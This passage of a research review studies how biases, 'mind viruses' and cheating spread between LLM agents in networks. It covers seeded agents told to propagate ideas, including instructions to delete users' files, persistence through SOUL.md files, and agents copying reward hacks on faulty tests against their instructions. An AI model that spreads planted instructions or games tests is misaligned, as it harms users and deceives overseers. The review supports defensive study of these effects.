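In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answer questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They started with a fully connected network and removed links at random until only a chain was left. For 500 questions that the network had answered correctly, they made one agent give a wrong answer and checked whether the network's final answer changed. Their score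 for this effect was highest in the fully connected network and up to 19% lower in the chain.

Useful information also spread more easily through dense networks. The researchers gave one agent the correct answer to each of another 500 questions, which the network had got wrong. The score for this effect was 10.5% higher in the fully connected network than in the chain. Overall accuracy was highest at intermediate densities.

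These percentages probably understate the difference between the layouts. The score divides each agent's effect by the square root of its number of links, and agents have five links in the full network but only one or two in the chain. If all agents are equally influential, then without this adjustment a wrong answer spoiled the chain's result about 45% as often as the full network's, rather than 81%.

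"Fully connected" also means something different here than in the averaging model. The agents answered in a fixed order, and each read the answers of all those before it. If we apply the averaging model to this layout and seed the first agent, the last one ends at 0.61, compared with 0.33 in the chain. The extra links carry the seeded agent's bias directly to later agents, and those near the start have few other messages to dilute it. So the finding that dense networks spread errors more doesn't show what happens when all the agents hear each other at once.

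Another experiment in the same paper seems to point the other way. Shen and colleagues inserted an adversarial prompt into one agent in networks running on GPT-4o. Chains and trees lost up to 11.8% of their performance, whereas a layout produced by the researchers' own method lost 1.24%. A network that spreads errors slowly can still be poor at recovering from them, possibly because an agent in a chain has only one earlier answer to work from and can't check it against others.

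The results in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) don't support the claim that sparse networks are safer, although Weckbecker and colleagues also cite the study for that claim. Huang's team put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors directly into its messages. The tasks were writing code, solving arithmetic puzzles, translating sentences and judging texts.

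| Structure | Systems tested | Average fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7% |
| Agents that all talk to each other | Camel, SPP | 10.5% |
| Hierarchy, with an agent that compares or reviews the others' work | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5% |

(The paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchy under the two kinds of fault, without explaining the difference, but still ranks it first.)

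Besides their structure, the systems differed in their prompts, roles and number of agents, which ranged from two to five. One of the chains and one of the flat systems only wrote code, the task that faulty agents damaged most, while neither hierarchy was limited to code. These differences make the ranking suggestive at best, but they give no reason to think that a chain is safe.

Recovery also depends on other agents recognising the error. Self-collaboration, a chain of three agents, scored 76.2 on code with no faults and 43.3 with a faulty programmer. When Huang and colleagues told the agents to challenge each other's work and added an inspector to correct messages, the score rose to 75.0. If no message mentions a preference for lions, an inspector would have nothing to correct. A hierarchy's advantage in catching mistakes may therefore not apply to subliminal bias, unless the reviewing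 agent objects to the talk about numbers.

### Evaluators' preferences in a chain and a full network

Liu (2026) reports in *Contagion Networks* that the same three agents suppress a preference when connected in a chain but amplify it when fully connected. This would be the most relevant result on how a bias spreads if it held up, but the evidence is weak.

The agents were copies of DeepSeek-chat. Each chose among five ways of answering a question, such as reasoning step by step or citing evidence. An evaluating agent compared two of the agent's answers, and the agent became more likely to use the winning answer's method in later rounds. One evaluator was told to prefer structured answers, another had neutral instructions, and the third preferred evidence. Liu measured influence as the change in an agent's probabilities for the five methods over 20 rounds, relative to their original size.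 Average influence ranged from 0.14 to 0.30 across the six pairs of agents.

Liu estimated how much of a preference survives along a chain of agents by multiplying the influence measured at three successive links, which gave an average of 0.0126 over four runs. This product doesn't measure how much of the first agent's preference reached the last. Multiplying three numbers below 1 always gives a number smaller than any of them, and the influence measure ignores direction, so a move away from the evaluator's preference counts as much as a move towards it.

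The evidence for amplification has similar problems. Liu arranges the agents' influences in a matrix and predicts a cascade when its spectral radius, which measures how much applying the matrix repeatedly can enlarge a signal, is above 1. Each agent's influence on itself is set at 1, so the radius exceeds 1 whenever all the agents have any positive influence on each other, as Liu acknowledges. The radius was 1.39 for real evaluators and 1.19 for evaluators that flipped a coin. The average influence of a single link was 0.20 for real evaluators and 0.13 for coin flips in one test, and 0.15 and 0.17 in another. Neither difference was significant.

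When Liu ran the fully connected network, the agents' choices did become slightly less varied. Their entropy, which is 1.609 when all five methods are equally likely, fell by between 0.014 and 0.026, or less than 2%. In a separate test, an agent with just one evaluator ended with an entropy of 1.577, lower than any agent's in the supposed cascade. The results don't establish a difference between the two layouts, though they are compatible with one.

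### Where the seeded agent sits

Weckbecker and colleagues expect a network with a central hub to be particularly vulnerable to subliminal bias. They reason that the bias weakens with distance, and that a hub keeps distances short. This is a conjecture, since they tested no network with a hub.

In the averaging model, the conjecture holds when the hub is seeded. Seeding a spoke gives the lowest average in the table, because the hub mixes the spoke's message with four others before passing anything on. If the seed is equally likely to be any of the six agents, the hub-and-spoke network falls between the other two layouts. The other five agents end up with an average bias of 0.31 in the one-way chain, 0.36 in the hub-and-spoke network and 0.44 in the fully connected one.

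How far a bias spreads would depend largely on how the hub handles messages. If it forwards each one unchanged, a bias seeded in one spoke reaches all the others with little dilution. But if it condenses five reports into a single instruction, a number that only one report mentions could easily disappear.

Studies of visible errors support the idea that position matters. Huang and colleagues found that faulty agents did slightly more damage when they assigned work than when they carried it out. In Camel, the score on code was 25.3 when the faulty agent gave the instructions and 29.3 when it followed them. In MetaGPT, the score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. Agents that take instructions from a hub may likewise be more inclined to repeat its enthusiasm for a number.

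In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let agents build their own network, which began with four unconnected agents and grew over 100 steps. At each step, agents wrote messages to possible partners, and the recipients decided how much communication to accept, measured in tokens, rounds of discussion and reasoning effort. The researchers then froze the network and had agents based on Gemini-3.5-Flash answer 50 questions, with five rounds for each.

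False claims from central agents spread faster and reached more of the network, while those from agents at the edge often stayed contained. Correct evidence also spread better from the centre. However, the experiment compared networks with reliable prominent agents to networks with unreliable ones. The quality of the information therefore changed along with where it came from, so the results don't isolate the effect of position.

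The same study suggests that an agent's instructions can determine whether it becomes central. Agents told to explain generally became more prominent than agents told to verify, even when the verifiers ran on a stronger model. The procedure added to this prominence by offering the more prominent type as a partner more often. Still, if agents choose their own contacts, we can't treat the position of a seeded agent as random. An agent instructed to win others over to a number might attract more links than one that simply does its job.

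Reducing the influence of prominent agents had mixed effects. When Zhang and Krishnamurthy cut back the messages from explainers to verifiers, truthfulness rose modestly in networks with less reliable explainers but fell in networks with more reliable ones. An operator who weakens a hub to limit hidden bias could therefore also lose useful information.

### How many biased agents it takes

A network might contain more than one biased agent, either because someone seeded several or because copies of one fine-tuned model share a bias. Berjawi and colleagues varied the number of biased agents in a fully connected network of 50 Llama 3.2 agents. Opinions ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Up to ten biased agents stayed at +2 throughout, and the rest started at −1, 0 or 1 and could move by one step per round. In each of ten rounds, every agent read all the others' opinions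 and reasons. The researchers repeated each setting 15 times.

For comparison, Berjawi and colleagues used the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard mathematical model of how opinions spread among people. Each agent's next opinion is a mix of its original opinion and the average of what it hears, and they gave the two equal weight. For agents that start at 0, this is the same as the averaging model above with r = 0.5.

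The table shows how far the unbiased agents moved, on average, towards the biased position.

| Biased agents out of 50 | Friedkin–Johnsen | AI regulation | Vaccine mandates | Immigration limits | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

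On three of the four topics, the agents moved towards the "biased" position even when no agent was biased. With ten biased agents, the total shift on climate was 1.92, but this was only 1.15 more than with none. With two biased agents, the agents moved less than they did with none. The network without biased agents is therefore an essential baseline, as the random numbers were in the six-agent experiment.

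The Llama agents moved much further than the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicted, but this result depends heavily on the equal weighting, which the researchers chose rather than fitted to the data. AI regulation gives the clearest test because the agents hardly moved on it by themselves. If we set r = 0.95 and weight all the agents equally, averaging reproduces the shift of 1.49 with ten biased agents. The same settings predict a shift of 0.53 with two biased agents, about twice the measured 0.25. No single r fits both results because influence grew faster with the number of biased agents than averaging allows.

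This makes it harder to predict the effect of one seeded agent from experiments with ten. It also makes repeated exposure more important. Several agents that agree may influence a reader by more than their share of the messages, and an average doesn't account for that.

### When discussion amplifies a weak bias

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses a model from the physics of magnets to explain how a group can become far more biased than its members. The agents choose between two options over several rounds and see each other's choices. Let m be the group's average choice, from −1 if everyone picks the second option to +1 if everyone picks the first. Leaving out the random variation in small groups, the average changes as follows:

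m(t+1) = tanh[(λ z m(t) + h) ÷ T]

Here λ is how strongly an agent conforms, z is how many other agents it hears from, and h is its own bias. T is the sampling temperature, and raising it makes a model's choice of words more random. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between −1 and 1. Amplification becomes strong when λz ÷ T is above about 1.

Suppose h ÷ T is 0.05, so an agent alone picks the first option 52.5% of the time. Discussion raises this to 55% if λz ÷ T is 0.5, and to 94% if λz ÷ T is 1.5. A small change in conformity or temperature can turn a barely measurable bias into near-agreement. The change is more gradual in a group of ten or fewer than in a very large one.

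Extra links also have a different effect in Okawa's model than in the averaging model. In the averaging model, each agent divides a fixed amount of attention among its neighbours, so adding neutral neighbours dilutes the bias. In Okawa's model, the neighbours' influence adds up, so more links make any existing majority harder to resist. Which model fits a given network better depends on whether its agents respond to the proportion of neighbours who agree or to the number who do.

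Okawa tested the predictions on 11 models from five families, using two tasks: choosing between the letters O and I, and assigning sets of duties to a man or a woman. Okawa could also strengthen a model's bias directly by raising the probability of one answer. At low temperatures, even weak biases grew into near-unanimous choices within a few rounds, while higher temperatures prevented this. Fewer links between agents also weakened the consensus.

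Mixing models also helped, at least in groups of three. With three identical copies of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek, the final average ranged from −0.7 to 0.5, depending on the model and the added bias. With one of each, it ranged from −0.5 to 0.2. Okawa attributes this to different models responding differently to the same majority, which makes them less likely to all shift in the same direction.

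Low temperature amplifies a model's bias even without a network, which complicates the evidence. A model that prefers one of two answers by 55% to 45% at a temperature of 1 will choose it about 88% of the time at 0.1. Growth in the bias over successive rounds is better evidence of influence between agents. But Okawa's estimates of λ for the GPT models were negative, meaning that the models leaned slightly away from the majority, so conformity can't easily explain a biased consensus among them.

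In all these tests, the agents shared a bias from the start, whereas a subliminal bias begins with one agent. The results may be more relevant once the number has passed through a network and left many agents slightly more inclined to name the lion. If those agents then had to agree on a favourite animal, they would see each other's answers, and conforming to them could amplify the subliminal bias, though no one has tested this.

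Conformity would probably have the opposite effect on the lion. Agent 5 in the six-agent chain almost never named it, even after conversations about the chosen numbers. In a group of such agents, the majority would nearly always start with some other animal, and pressure to agree would lead the few agents that chose the lion to switch. A hidden bias is more likely to spread when the options are already almost evenly balanced, as they might be when agents choose between two similar job candidates or two versions of a program.

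## Frontier models and agents in use: what spreads in plain sight

The six-agent chain used models with 7 and 8 billion weights, far smaller than the ones companies now use as agents. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a subliminal bias passes from one frontier model to another. But there is evidence on whether irrelevant text still shifts the answers of large models, and on whether these models take up and pass on what other agents tell them. A bias like the one carried by 613 would need both effects to spread.

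### Irrelevant text and larger models

Boix-Adsera and Tessler asked several frontier models questions with two possible answers. They put irrelevant text before each question, such as a list of animals or a story with typing errors. They looked for the versions of this text that most shifted the models toward each answer, then tested each version on 100 new answers.

| Model | Answer counted | First version | Second version |
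|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | "Yes", it is conscious | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Prefers 5 to 7 | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | "Yes", one harm is right if it prevents five greater ones | 31% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Disagrees with the same claim | 8% | 76% |

Irrelevant text can evidently sway even large models that reason, but these are close to worst cases. For the first three models, the researchers picked questions that the model didn't already answer the same way nearly every time. Each text also combined many weak influences, whereas the agents in the lion experiment discussed a single number. No agent had to pass the text on, either. Another agent's rewording might preserve a list of animals but would almost certainly remove a pattern of typing errors.

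The link between numbers and animals doesn't clearly weaken in larger models either. Velmurugan found it slightly weaker in the 70B Llama model than in the 8B one, but the difference was within the statistical uncertainty, and the link was stronger in the 70B model for 6 of the 18 animals.

### Mind viruses in a coding team

On the second question, the closest evidence comes from a study of overt influence. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave six agents a shared coding project, with 30 turns each and a tool for sending private messages. The seeded agent could only send messages, and its system prompt gave it an idea and encouraged it to spread that idea. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over people. An automated search had already selected prompts that spread well.

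At the end, each of the other agents learned that its context was about to be wiped and had one last turn to write in its memory file. A judge model scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, given when the file clearly argued for the idea, counted as adoption. This strict criterion excludes agents that only replied politely, but it can also miss agents that adopted the idea and neglected their memory files. This apparently happened to DeepSeek V3.2 with the idea that AI systems deserve moral concern.

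Benign ideas spread among most of the models. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The agents also acted on the ideas they wrote about. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that were supposed to be building a software toolkit began writing code to translate whale calls.

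In the fully connected team, the seeded agent could message everyone directly, so high adoption there doesn't show that the idea passed between agents that started out neutral. The researchers therefore tried a second layout, in which the seeded agent could reach only one teammate, who could reach the others. Adoption was much lower, mostly because the idea didn't spread from that teammate to the others. The search had selected the prompts for their success in the fully connected team, which may explain some of the drop.

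### A chain with wiped context

To study longer chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues had agents meet in pairs, with each agent on its own computer. After ten turns each, the agents lost their context and kept only their files. One of these files was SOUL.md, which OpenClaw, a popular framework for autonomous agents, inserts into the agent's system prompt at the start of every session. The agent can edit this file.

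The researchers also tested instructions to take actions ranging from creating a text file with an advertisement to deleting a user's files. An agent counted as infected if its files contained the instructions and were likely to make it spread them when it next woke up. The table shows what happened when infected agents met new agents.

| Where the sender kept the instructions | Share of later meetings | New agent infected | Sender failed to pass them on | New agent didn't take them up |
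|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, seeded agent | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| SOUL.md, later agents | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file, later agents | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

An agent that had saved the instructions in an ordinary file often overlooked or ignored them in the next session. An editable file that is loaded into the system prompt is therefore a serious weakness, because it turns something an agent once read into a standing instruction.

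The success rate stayed roughly constant from hop to hop, but the researchers started each hop from agents infected at the previous one, so this rate excludes chains that had already ended. Across the two kinds of file, later meetings succeeded about half the time. In a single line of six agents, the instructions would reach the last one in only about 4% of runs (0.61 × 0.50⁴). The number of newly infected agents would grow from hop to hop only if each infected agent met more than two new ones.

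Ideas also changed as they spread. Some kept spreading for ten hops after losing most of their content. One began as praise for American dominance and ended up as remarks about how much agents depend on their hardware and operating system. An overt idea can keep spreading after drifting like this, but if enthusiasm for 613 drifted into enthusiasm for numbers in general, its link to lions would probably disappear.

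Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the action instructions even when they were in its own SOUL.md, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. GPT-5.4, which had been immune to AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible to these instructions as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A model's resistance therefore depends on what is spreading, and a more capable model isn't always safer. The search had mostly tuned the prompts to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so other models may look more resistant than they are, but a dedicated search against Sonnet 4.6 also failed.

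Agents also spread the instructions less when they had work to do, mainly because the work distracted them. Agents that believed they were on a social network trusted messages less. When the researchers built a small imitation of such a network, none of their instructions spread through posts alone, partly because the other posts diluted them.

### Copying a teammate's cheating

An agent can also copy behaviour that nobody asked it to spread. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but an agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

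In most of the experiments, Vaid controlled what an agent saw of its teammates' work. One experiment varied how many cheats appeared in a shared record, each labeled as accepted by the system.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row shows that the cheating started easily. In another experiment, the same model cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

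Rejected cheats could still lead other agents to cheat. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Those agents had seen working code for passing the test, even if it was labeled as rejected.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

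This gap is probably too large to be the effect of copying alone. Vaid varied the pattern of links and whether the honest agents posted warnings, but didn't assign most of the cheating neighbours, which began cheating during the experiment. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of agents cheated on the first of two problems. At most six of the 191 unplanted agents in a network (3%) could have seen the planted cheat by then, so at least 8% of those that hadn't seen it must have cheated too. They may have done so because they saw honest teammates fail the faulty test. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail it, and none did with an empty record.

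The 2% figure is probably so low because it includes the networks that worked on the second problem, where none of 3,055 agents cheated. Those networks also had a planted cheater, but its example had no effect. This result is better evidence about the problem than about whether cheating persists, because each agent worked on only one problem.

The increase over time is better evidence of spread. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds, while little changed except what the neighbours had written.

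Two other experiments tested persistence directly by giving agents a new problem and an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record on the first. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the influence evidently came from the conversation context and wasn't passed on through the notes.

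### A much smaller effect in a second experiment

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, found much less influence in a similar setting. They formed 420 teams, each with a scripted teammate and three agents running on the same model. The teammate either admitted to cheating, said it had honestly reported a faulty test, or stayed silent. They assigned teams to these conditions at random and used seven models in all.

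When the teammate stayed silent, 62.9% of agents cheated. The rate rose to 66.2% when the teammate admitted cheating and fell to 55.7% when it gave an honest example. Results differed widely between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 78.3% to 98.3% after the admission and to 45.0% after the honest example. The two Claude models never cheated, although more than 90% of their agents read the message. GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated and never read the message. In 86% of cases, it had written the forbidden answer before the teammate spoke.

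Each agent in these teams also had a different task, so it couldn't copy a teammate's code, and no official label marked the admission as accepted. Both differences could explain why the effect was smaller than Vaid's.

The agents hardly talked to each other, which may matter more for a network. Their instructions discouraged posting in the team chat, and only 60 of 1,260 did. Ozer and colleagues found no clear sign that influence passed on from one ordinary agent to another. The lion experiment avoided the lack of communication by having every agent write to the next.

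### Overt and hidden spread compared

| | Hidden animal preference (Weckbecker and colleagues) | Mind viruses (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | Cheating (Vaid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the first recipient | Animal named 3.1 times as often as after a random number | 61% infected | Cheating up by 41 to 77 percentage points |
| Further on | 1.4 times as often at the fifth hop | About half of later meetings succeed | 30% of agents after four rounds |
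| After the context is gone | Not tested | Survives in files | Mostly disappears |
| What the recipient can see | The number, but not its link to the animal | The idea and the request to spread it | The forbidden code |
| Effect of a warning | Not tested | Stops the spread | Reduces it, less so after acceptance |

The first row mixes ratios with percentages, which makes the hidden effect hard to judge, and odds allow a fairer comparison between rare and common answers. One accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by about 7 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 31 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 62 for GPT-4.1. A chosen number roughly tripled an animal's odds at Agent 1, because most of the animals were rare answers, and the odds of a rare answer change by nearly the same factor as its rate.

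The hidden effect was therefore weaker, but the difference looks larger than it is because so few answers named the lion. If an agent were equally likely to choose either of two options, tripling the odds of one would raise its probability from 50% to 75%. No one has shown that a number can shift an important decision this much, and the effect on truthfulness was far smaller.

Selection also affects this comparison, because the numbers and the mind viruses were the best results of a search, whereas the cheats were mostly ordinary code that other agents had written. The numbers and mind viruses are therefore a better guide to what an attacker might achieve, while the cheats are a better guide to what could happen by accident.

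### Why a warning might not stop a hidden preference

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that adding a short paragraph to an agent's SOUL.md completely stopped the action instructions from spreading. The paragraph described self-spreading ideas and included an instruction not to pass them on. Some agents with this warning persuaded the infected agent to clean up its files. The researchers then tried more than 150 new versions of the action instructions against warned Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, and none got past the first recipient.

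They think the warning works because a mind virus can't spread without a clear, prominent request to pass it on. Versions that lacked this request died out on their own, and the rest matched the warning's description.

In one of Vaid's experiments, a chat message in which an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. The warning had much less effect once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite it. A note from an honest agent in the shared record made almost no difference.

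An agent has no way to recognise a preference for lions in messages about the number 613. The messages did contain an order to spread enthusiasm for the number, so a warned agent might well refuse to pass it on, which would protect the agents further down the line. But the warned agent would already have read the message, and its own answers may have shifted. Someone could tell it to disregard any influence on its choice of animal only if they already knew about the link between 613 and lions.

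Refusing might also protect the agent itself. The difference between base and instruction-trained models hints that a number works only when the model takes on a liking for it. If so, an agent that rejects the enthusiasm may keep its usual preferences. A simple test would be to give the warning to the agents in the lion experiment. A warning would be less likely to help against a carrier that agents repeat for ordinary reasons, such as a figure in a report, if such a carrier has any effect at all. Papadopoulos and colleagues accept that their search was unlikely to find subtle mind viruses, and that a mind virus without an explicit request might work even on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

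### How agents interact now

Agents in current systems can influence each other in more ways than by passing messages down a line. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of up to 80 agents, each with its own virtual machine, that share a forum and a code repository. In one test, 45 agents searched for security flaws and reviewed each other's findings.

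Agents that share a repository don't necessarily read much of each other's work. In a project to build a game, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview avoided conflicts largely by keeping to their own files. Claude Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files much more. How much agents influence each other can therefore depend on the model, even when the network layout is the same.

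Anthropic also tested how well a model copes with an unreliable source. Four scripted scouts reported on routes, and one sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' decision accuracy fell to 0.62, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Mythos 5 could stay accurate because false reports eventually contradicted true ones. A message about a favourite number contradicts nothing, so the same ability may not help against it.

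Copies of one model can also behave alike without influencing each other. When 30 agents started on the game at the same moment, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. Someone who saw those stories appear one after another on a forum could easily conclude that the title was spreading.

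### What observers could see on Moltbook

The largest public record of agents talking to each other comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents in the network's first eight months. It found many of the statistical patterns that human communities show.

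Papadopoulos and colleagues searched an earlier collection of Moltbook posts, up to March 2026, for mind viruses. After removing a spam campaign, they used keywords and a judge model to narrow about 700,000 posts to around 2,000 apparent attempts to spread one, by some 400 authors. In nearly every case, one account or a few wrote most of the related posts. The clearest attempt came from seven accounts that posted at regular intervals. A few other agents followed the posts' instructions, but activity soon died away when the seven stopped, so the idea spread one hop at most.

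The one partial exception was a mock religion called Crustafarianism, which stayed active for a while after its main promoter slowed down. It had also become popular with people online, so the agents' owners may have helped spread it.

No study of deployed agents appears to have reported a subliminal bias, but observation alone could hardly reveal one. The search for mind viruses began with requests to repost or save a message, then followed shared links and phrases. No such text connects the carrier of a hidden preference, such as a number, to its target, such as an animal, so an observer who didn't know the pair would have to test every combination. A thousand numbers and 50 animals make 50,000 pairs, and about 2,500 of them would pass a test with a 5% false-alarm rate by chance. The pairing also depends on the model, and on Moltbook it is often uncertain whether an account even belongs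 to an agent.

Even a real association between a number and an animal could have another cause. Agents running on the same model might favour both without reading each other's posts. Agents with similar instructions might also seek out the same discussions, much as people choose friends who resemble them. Ozer and colleagues point out that this tendency has long made it hard to tell whether delinquent friends lead people to offend. They could separate peer influence from this tendency because they assigned teammates at random, but nobody can randomly assign posts that agents have already chosen to read.

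## How to design an experiment that can detect hidden transfer

After passing between agents several times, a hidden preference may change only one answer in a hundred, and no message will mention it. Experimenters can detect a change this small only by comparing networks that are identical except for whether the number the agents discuss is linked to the target.

### The quantity to estimate

Let k be the number of hops from the seeded agent. The effect to estimate is

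effect(k) = P(target at hop k | linked number) − P(target at hop k | placebo number)

A placebo number has no known link to the target, and goes through the same prompts and the same number of agents as the linked number. It should have as many digits as the linked number and be about as famous, because a famous number can have ordinary associations with the target. For example, Jewish tradition counts 613 commandments in the Torah, and the lion is a symbol of the tribe of Judah, so a model could have learned an ordinary association between 613 and lions. An arbitrary number would not closely match 613 in fame.

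Unlike a ratio, a difference in rates measures how many answers changed. Rises from 0.1% to 0.2% and from 10% to 20% are both doublings, but the second changes a hundred times as many answers. Targets that a model already names 5% or 10% of the time are easier to study than targets it almost never names.

The average should include conversations in which some agent dropped the number. Suppose half of the conversations no longer mention 613 by the fifth hop, and the rate of "lion" rises by two percentage points only in the other half. The average effect at that hop is one point. Reporting the two-point figure as well helps distinguish a number that gets lost from one that arrives but has little effect.

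### Control arms

Each arm of the experiment is a set of networks that get the same treatment. The arms below differ in what the seeded agent has to talk about.

| Arm | Subject of the conversation | Explanation it helps to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | None | None by itself, but it gives the base rate |
| Neutral conversation | The weather | Any conversation changes the answer |
| Placebo number | A number with no known link to lions | Enthusiasm for any number changes the answer |
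| Number linked to another animal | A number that favours the koala | Any number with a strong effect also favours the lion |
| Openly stated bias | A love of lions | The network or the questions could not have revealed any bias |
| Linked number | 613 | |

Weckbecker and colleagues ran the first, third and last of these. They may also have the data for the fourth, since their agents discussed ten numbers for each of ten animals. If they kept the full answers, they could count how often agents said "lion" after discussing the koala's numbers.

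The control animal shouldn't resemble the target too closely. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on number lists from teachers that favoured one of 30 colours, and the students often became more likely to name related colours too. If prompting works the same way, a number linked to the tiger might also make a model more likely to name the lion, so using that number as a control for the lion would hide part of the effect.

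The openly stated bias is a positive control. If Agent 5 ignores an open love of lions, we learn little about hidden preferences from failing to find one there. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, goes further by using graded doses. To find out how small a change the test questions could detect, Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. Kaplan also compared two samples of answers from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference.

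Both checks would work in a network. Experimenters could run the placebo arm twice and see how much the results differ. They could also add a message openly expressing a love of lions to one in 50 placebo conversations. If nearly every agent that reads such a message names the lion, the measured rate should rise by about two percentage points. An experiment that misses this rise can't rule out a hidden effect of the same size.

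For models that reason before they answer, Kaplan's results also suggest asking for the favourite animal both with reasoning on and with it off, which would be easy to do. One such model gave apparently normal answers even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share increased. In that case training had changed the model's weights, and nobody knows whether reasoning also masks the effect of a number in the context.

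### Choosing numbers on separate data

Any search through a thousand numbers will turn up some that scored well partly by luck, or that work only with the exact prompt used in the search. The test therefore needs new conversations and differently worded questions. After a preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan chose the two that had shifted most clearly, tested them in the main study with newly written questions, and counted only the new answers.

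The comparison also has to treat linked numbers and placebos the same way. Experimenters can compare the average linked number with the average placebo, or the best of ten linked numbers with the best of ten placebos. To make a claim about the best number, they could use half of the conversations to pick the best from each group, then compare those two in the other half.

### Editing messages and replaying them

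A difference between arms would show that the choice of number affects distant agents, but not which part of the messages is responsible. To find out, experimenters can change one thing in a recorded message and give the edited version to a fresh copy of the agent that received the original.

Vaid used this method to study how cheating spreads, planting an agent's real code in a team's shared record and changing one feature at a time, such as the label "accepted". In the same study, agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84, which is a reason to edit real messages instead of inventing new ones.

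The most useful edit swaps only the number. Doing this in both directions gives four kinds of message. The invented percentages below show how often the recipient might name the lion if the number alone caused the transfer.

| Source of the text | With 613 in it | With the placebo in it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation about 613 | 6% | 2% |
| Conversation about the placebo | 6% | 2% |

If the first row were 8% and 4% instead, text from the 613 conversations would add two percentage points whichever number it contained. That would mean the sender's liking for lions had affected its other words, and the preference itself was spreading. Swapping the numbers must not make a message false, though. An agent may remark that 613 is prime, so another prime, such as 617, would be a better placebo than 612.

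Three other edits test different parts of the explanation:

- **Deletion.** Replace every mention of 613 with "my favourite number". If the recipient still names the lion more often than after a placebo message edited in the same way, something other than the number is carrying the bias.
- **Paraphrase.** Reword the message but keep the number, to see whether the exact phrasing matters. An unbiased model from another family should do the rewording, because Gisler and colleagues found that even faithful paraphrases by a biased model can pass on its preference in training.
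- **Clearing the context.** Erase the recipient's conversation and ask again. If the recipient doesn't return to the base rate, the bias has probably survived in a memory file or some other stored text.

### A chain of Qwen, Llama and Qwen

A chain of different models can distinguish the spread of a number from the spread of a preference without any editing. The first and last agents are copies of Qwen2.5-7B, and the middle one is Llama-3.1-8B. The first agent's system prompt tells it to love the number 613. The last agent reads only what the Llama model writes. The test works if 613 makes Qwen favour the lion but has no such effect on Llama.

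| What passes between agents | Llama names the lion | Llama mentions 613 | Last Qwen names the lion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number | At the placebo rate | Yes | Above the placebo rate |
| The preference | At the placebo rate | Yes | At the placebo rate |
| Hints about lions in the text | Above the placebo rate | Perhaps | Above the placebo rate |
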